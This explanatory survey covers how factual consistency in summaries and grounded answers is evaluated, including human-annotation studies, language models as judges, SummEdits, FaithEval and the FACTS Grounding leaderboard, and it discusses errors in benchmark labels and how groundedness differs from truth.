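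For example, a reference might say that a guard slipped outside Buckingham Palace on Thursday. This could give three units: a guard slipped, it happened outside the palace, and it happened on Thursday. A summary that leaves out only the day would score 2/3.

RoSE has about 22,000 summary-level annotations of 28 systems on three datasets. Agreement between annotators was about 0.75, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers, so untrained judges can agree well when the question is narrow enough. But RoSE measures whether a summary includes the reference's content, not whether it is consistent with the source, so a summary could include all of that content and also invent a fact without lowering its basic score.

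The researchers also tested broader ratings on 100 articles. Some workers rated how well a summary covered the article's important content, while others rated summaries without seeing the article. Across 12 systems, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.926, and both groups strongly favored longer summaries. The workers were apparently rating what they liked in general, even when asked about the article. These were crowd ratings of content, so the result doesn't directly discredit SummEval's expert ratings of consistency.

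RoSE also shows that small samples limit human evaluation. When two systems differed by one to two ROUGE-1 points, a study of 100 articles, the number used in SummEval, had only about a 20% chance of detecting a real difference. With 500 articles, the chance was about 50%.

### Language models as judges

SummEval became a standard test for language models that rate summaries. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the quality to judge, and had it write the evaluation steps. GPT-4 then followed those steps to score each summary from 1 to 5.

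Whole-number scores produce many ties, so G-Eval weights each possible score by its probability. If the model gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so the researchers estimated them by asking for each score 20 times.

G-Eval's Spearman correlation with the consistency ratings of individual summaries was 0.507, compared with 0.115 for ROUGE-L and 0.446 for UniEval, the best earlier metric on average. Across all four qualities, G-Eval averaged 0.514.

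The order reversed on RoSE, where Liu, Fabbri and colleagues report a tau of 0.27 for G-Eval with GPT-4 and 0.47 for ROUGE-1 on individual CNN/DailyMail summaries. RoSE's human scores count content shared with a reference, which is close to what ROUGE measures, while SummEval's judges rated each summary directly. A metric's rank therefore depends partly on what the human judges were asked to do.

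The ceiling effect also complicates tests of language models. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from one system full marks for consistency, so the correlation with human ratings could not be calculated. The paper cites this as an extreme case of generosity, but GPT-4's scores were almost right, since SummEval's experts had given the same system an average of 4.96 out of 5.

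Liu, Iter and colleagues found a clearer bias on another dataset. G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than human-written ones, even where human judges preferred the human ones. A model may also have trained on public test data. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) used RoSE partly because its release date made it very unlikely that OpenAI's models had trained on its labels. SummEval's ratings had been online since 2020.

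### Criticism and recent use

Dai and colleagues argue that researchers rely too heavily on correlations from news data. They cite a study in which question-based and entailment checkers correlated with human judgments at 0.45 to 0.59 on news summaries but only -0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical ones. They recommend first testing whether a metric detects obvious errors, then comparing it with human ratings of systems that differ in quality. Next, they would test it on the latest systems, which are probably closer in quality. Last, they would test whether it matches human preferences between pairs of summaries and identifies finer problems.

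Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of text. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) collected human judgments of summaries from nine domains. Some of the summaries were written by large language models, which SummEval does not include. Checkers not based on large language models did poorly at detecting those models' hallucinations. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) tested language models as judges in six domains and two languages, and no model was best at judging every quality.

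Researchers continued to use SummEval after these benchmarks appeared, although its summaries come from models of 2017 to 2019. *Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, December 2025) used it to test ways of detecting hallucinations in language model output. A method that checks each sentence together with its neighbors reached a balanced accuracy of 70%, close to the 71.5% of GraphEval, an earlier method that splits summaries into simple subject-verb-object statements. Agrawal's more elaborate version of GraphEval reached only 53%.

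Agrawal describes a score of 5 as complete consistency and gives a "consistency-label ratio" of 33.2%. If this ratio means that only a third of the summaries were consistent, it conflicts with the expert ratings. A summary that did not get a 5 from all three experts averages at least a third of a point below 5, so system averages as high as SummEval's are possible only if more than half of the summaries got a 5 from all three.

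## Language models as checkers, and the move from summaries to grounded answers

By 2023, general-purpose language models could check a summary by following written instructions, without special training. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) tested how well they did this. Philippe Laban, who had led the work on SummaC, was by then at Salesforce, and the team also included the researchers who had led the work on FactCC and QAFactEval.

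They started with 150 hand-picked examples from FactCC's artificial data. These were 25 consistent sentences and 25 with each of five kinds of error: wrong dates, names, numbers, pronouns and negations. (The paper gives XSum as the source of FactCC's data, but the original examples came from CNN/DailyMail.) GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 91.3%, below the far smaller QAFactEval (93.6%) and SummaC (96.8%).

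That ranking is weak evidence. With only 25 consistent sentences, misjudging one changes balanced accuracy by two points. The researchers also suspected that the small checkers were unusually well suited to detecting such simple errors. One version of SummaC had been trained on FactCC's artificial data.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The researchers also had the models explain their verdicts. Annotators read more than 3,600 explanations from sixteen models, all for summaries with a known error. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's Bard explained the error correctly more than half the time. Nine models did so less than 10% of the time.

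In one example, an article about a television baking show reported that the judge Mary Berry had announced she would not stay with it. The summary called her "he". GPT-4 identified the wrong pronoun. Alpaca, a much smaller model, also rejected the summary, but gave the false reason that the article never mentioned Berry's announcement. A test that scores only the verdict would give both models full credit.

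An editor who relied on Alpaca's explanation would delete a statement that the article supports. A wrong explanation also suggests that the model reached its verdict partly by luck, so it may do worse on other summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were 5 to 10 points more accurate than Claude's, but it gave only about half as many correct explanations.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers told each model to flag one kind of error and ignore the rest. When told to flag only wrong names, GPT-4 caught 96% of them, but only 20.5% of the summaries it flagged had one. The five kinds of error were equally common, so it would have scored 20% by flagging every summary. GPT-4 could tell that something was wrong but did not limit itself to the kind of error it had been told to find.

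### Errors in the benchmarks' own labels

Laban and colleagues then tested checkers on AggreFact, a benchmark of human-labeled news summaries adapted from the SummaC collection. GPT-4 scored 73.6%, and no checker reached 80%. To find out whether labeling errors partly explained the low scores, an annotator read GPT-4's explanations for the 101 summaries that it had judged inconsistent but that were labeled consistent. In 80 cases, the explanation identified a real error. At least 6% of AggreFact's labels are therefore wrong, and checkers lost points when they correctly rejected those summaries.

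The annotator did not review the opposite cases, in which GPT-4 accepted a summary that the dataset rejected, so the exercise doesn't give a corrected accuracy for GPT-4.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reviewed disagreements in both directions. They ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,600 SummEval summaries and 235 from QAGS-C, another set of labeled news summaries. A SummEval summary counted as consistent only if all three experts had given it a 5, and 81.6% met that standard. Two of the researchers then reviewed all 41 disagreements in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

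When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 55 of 63 SummEval cases and 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases. When only GPT-5 Mini disagreed, they sided with it in 3 of 10 SummEval cases and 1 of 12 QAGS-C cases.

However, the reviewers could see each model's explanation and the words it had marked as inconsistent. Both models had flagged 34 SummEval summaries that the experts considered consistent, and the reviewers agreed with the models on all 34. The experts may have missed 34 errors, but a plausible explanation next to the text may also have swayed the reviewers. No one reviewed the same conflicts without the explanations, so the study can't separate these effects. The study provides better evidence of mistakes in the old labels than of the models' accuracy.

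### How SummEdits works

Finding every possible error in a finished summary requires careful reading of a long document, which helps explain why annotators so often disagree. Laban and colleagues designed a new benchmark, SummEdits, to make each judgment smaller:

1. An annotator reads a document and a summary of it, called the seed summary, and discards the summary if it is badly written or inconsistent with the document.
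2. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, writes many slightly edited versions of the seed summary.
3. The same annotator labels each version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The researchers then remove the borderline ones.

In one seed summary of a Shakespeare scene, Cominius warns about the banished general Marcius, saying that "his alliance with the Volscians will bring great danger to Rome". Changing "alliance" to "collaboration" keeps the summary consistent with the scene, but changing the clause to "his alliance with the Romans will bring great danger to the Volscians" makes it inconsistent. An annotator who has just read the scene can judge either edit in seconds.

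The finished benchmark has 6,348 summaries from ten domains, including news, podcasts, US bills, scientific abstracts and sales calls. It cost about $3,000, or 47 cents per summary. The researchers estimated that the older method used for FRANK took 30 minutes per summary, which would cost $10 at the same pay rate, about twenty times as much.

Inter-annotator agreement was 0.82 before the researchers removed the borderline cases and 0.92 afterward. Some of the improvement over earlier benchmarks therefore comes from leaving out the hardest judgments. Comparing summaries side by side probably also raises agreement. For *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of long fiction, annotators compared each faulty summary with a sound one and reached an agreement of 0.902.

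| Checker | Balanced accuracy on SummEdits |
|---|---|
| SummaC | 58.8% |
| QAFactEval | 65.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.3% |
| GPT-4 | 82.4% |
| GPT-4, also given the seed summary | 88.9% |
| Human annotators (estimate) | 90.9% |

SummaC's fall from 96.8% on the FactCC examples supports the suspicion that those examples suited it. GPT-4 came closest to the human annotators but was 8.5 points behind. The annotators had an advantage, because they had already read and approved the seed summary. When GPT-4 was also given the seed summary, the gap shrank to 2 points. GPT-4's score without the seed summary is the better guide to practical use, where a checker has no verified version of the summary to compare with.

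Some errors were also easy to find because GPT-3.5 Turbo often changed several things at once. The models' average accuracy rose from 59.2% for summaries with one type of error to 74.1% for those with four. Because the errors came from deliberate edits, SummEdits can't show which summarization models make the fewest mistakes.

Its yes-or-no labels have another drawback for long summaries: a summary with one bad sentence out of fifteen gets the same label as a summary with fifteen bad ones. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, compared checkers on long documents and found that scores based on the share of consistent sentences evaluated the checkers more reliably.

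### Harder edits and newer models

*SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) addressed the problem of easy edits. It required a language model to pick an exact phrase, supply a replacement and explain the inconsistency this would create, rather than rewrite the whole summary. In a pilot study, annotators judged 49% of Claude 3 Opus's edits to be controlled, inconsistent, complex and well explained, compared with 30% when it rewrote the summary freely.

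The full benchmark has 4,241 summaries, half of them inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall detection accuracy, at about 74%. Claude 3 Opus was best at both detecting an inconsistency and explaining it, with a combined score of 0.49 out of 1. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 87% of the inconsistent summaries, but its overall accuracy was only 54%, which means it also flagged about 80% of the consistent ones.

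Some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. Two models were used to build it, and in the earlier pilot, about 6% to 8% of their controlled edits did not make the summary inconsistent. Thorat and colleagues also studied 350 faulty explanations and found that 45% attributed the error to an unrelated part of the text.

The newest models they tested, in a 2025 revision, were from the Gemini 2.0 generation, and the SummEdits results above date from 2023. These scores don't show how hard either benchmark is for late-2026 models.

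More recent tests, such as *FaithBench* (2025), use other data. *FaithBench* collected summaries by ten language models, choosing ones that popular checkers had disagreed about. Most checkers were right only about half the time on these hard cases, but that figure doesn't apply to ordinary summaries.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked content that the supplied sources contradict or don't support. GPT-6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, missing 5.9% of the faulty answers and flagging 28.8% of the sound ones. Perplexity Decider, a much cheaper model that outputs only a verdict and probabilities, had the same balanced accuracy but missed 31.5% of the faulty answers and flagged 3.2% of the sound ones.

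These two models have equal scores but would suit different uses. GPT-6 Sol had to answer without explaining, and some of its apparent false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, as happened with AggreFact.

### From summaries to retrieved documents

Many AI systems now search for documents and have a language model answer a question from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer is grounded if the documents support it, so groundedness is factual consistency applied to answers instead of summaries. *Luna* (2024) presents a small checker for such answers and uses faithfulness, groundedness and attribution as names for the same property. The checker is a modified entailment model, the kind of tool SummaC used for summaries.

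At Salesforce, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, tested whether a model's own answers stay grounded when the documents are flawed. They had a language model alter or write the documents, then checked the results with another model, human annotators and word matching. The benchmark has about 4,900 questions in three groups:

- Unanswerable: The documents are on the right topic but lack the answer. One question compares groups of Dallas commuters in 2009, but the text has figures only for 2015. The correct response is "unknown".
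- Inconsistent: Two documents give different answers, such as different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. The correct response is "conflict".
- Counterfactual: The document argues for something false, such as that wood is magnetic. The correct response is the document's false answer.

The prompts told the models to use only the documents and, for the first two groups, when to answer "unknown" or "conflict". Many of the 18 models still failed. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly with the original documents but recognized only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones. On inconsistent documents, the Phi-3 models averaged 5.8% and the GPT-4 models 89.4%.

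When Ming and colleagues added instructions to watch for conflicts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on normal documents fell from 90% to 85%.

In the counterfactual group, GPT-4o chose the true answer 96.3% of the time without a document. With a document that supported a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time, while people scored 95% on a sample. GPT-4o had the same knowledge of science in both tests, so its low score shows that it often kept to the true answer when the instructions required the false one.

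### Which later work reuses these studies

FaithEval is linked to the earlier summary research mainly through shared ideas and two authors who had worked on SummEdits. It cites SummEdits as earlier research on faithfulness but takes its questions from other datasets.

Other researchers have used FaithEval directly. *aiXamine* (2025) includes all three groups of questions in a suite of safety tests for language models. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models developed at Thomson Reuters, uses the unanswerable and inconsistent groups but leaves out the counterfactual one, where the correct answer is false. It also uses two datasets from the SummaC benchmark, CoGenSumm and XSumFaith. Neither dataset came from Salesforce, and Laban helped assemble the SummaC collection before joining the company.

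LongNovel takes its English chapters and their summaries from BookSum, a dataset that Kryściński and colleagues created at Salesforce. It also cites FactCC's name swaps and added negations as an early way of inserting errors automatically.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) cites FaithEval for the idea of counterfactual questions but takes its data from elsewhere. Its benchmark pairs each question with two nearly identical documents, only one of which contains enough information to answer. The pairing exposes a model that answers "unknown" to everything, which would get full marks on a test made up only of unanswerable questions.

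The best-known grounding benchmark resembles the Salesforce work but doesn't reuse its data. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by whether their long answers stay consistent with a supplied document. People wrote new prompts for it, including summarization tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, reports that FACTS Grounding has 1,719 examples and that three language models judge each answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest early score, 83.6%.

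*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a later version that kept the prompts but updated the judges, so the same answer could get a different score in each version. The rankings also depend on how well language models check a text against its source, the ability that SummEdits was designed to measure.

### Groundedness and truth

Liu and colleagues, in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, measured how much a source-only check penalizes true additions by running the same four automatic methods with and without web evidence. With the source alone, the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

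| Dataset | Source material | Human summaries | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese fiction | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| SciNews | Research papers | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DiverseSumm | Groups of news articles | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| VISTA | Academic talks | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| EurLexSum | EU legal documents | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The human summaries were already ahead on four of the five datasets, so their overall advantage didn't come from outside knowledge. Outside knowledge mattered most on SciNews, where writers add background for the public. So checking an answer only against its source document is least suitable when a good answer should include more explanation than the document.

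A false claim could still pass the wider check if the source supported it, because Liu and colleagues added web pages to the source instead of replacing it. All four methods relied on GPT-5.4 to split the summaries into claims and verify them, so they may share its mistakes.

Groundedness is a good stand-in for truthfulness only when the documents are accurate and the unsupported additions are mostly false. Such additions were usually false when they came from the news systems of 2020, but not when they came from the human writers in SciNews. FaithEval's counterfactual questions deliberately use inaccurate documents, so a perfectly grounded model would answer every one of them falsely.

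For some tasks, such as finding out what a contract requires, the user needs an answer grounded in the document, even if the contract's terms rest on a factual mistake. But someone who asks whether wood is magnetic wants the truth, so if the document says it is, the most useful reply would report that claim and warn that it is false. FaithEval prompts models for only "the exact answer", which leaves no room for the warning.
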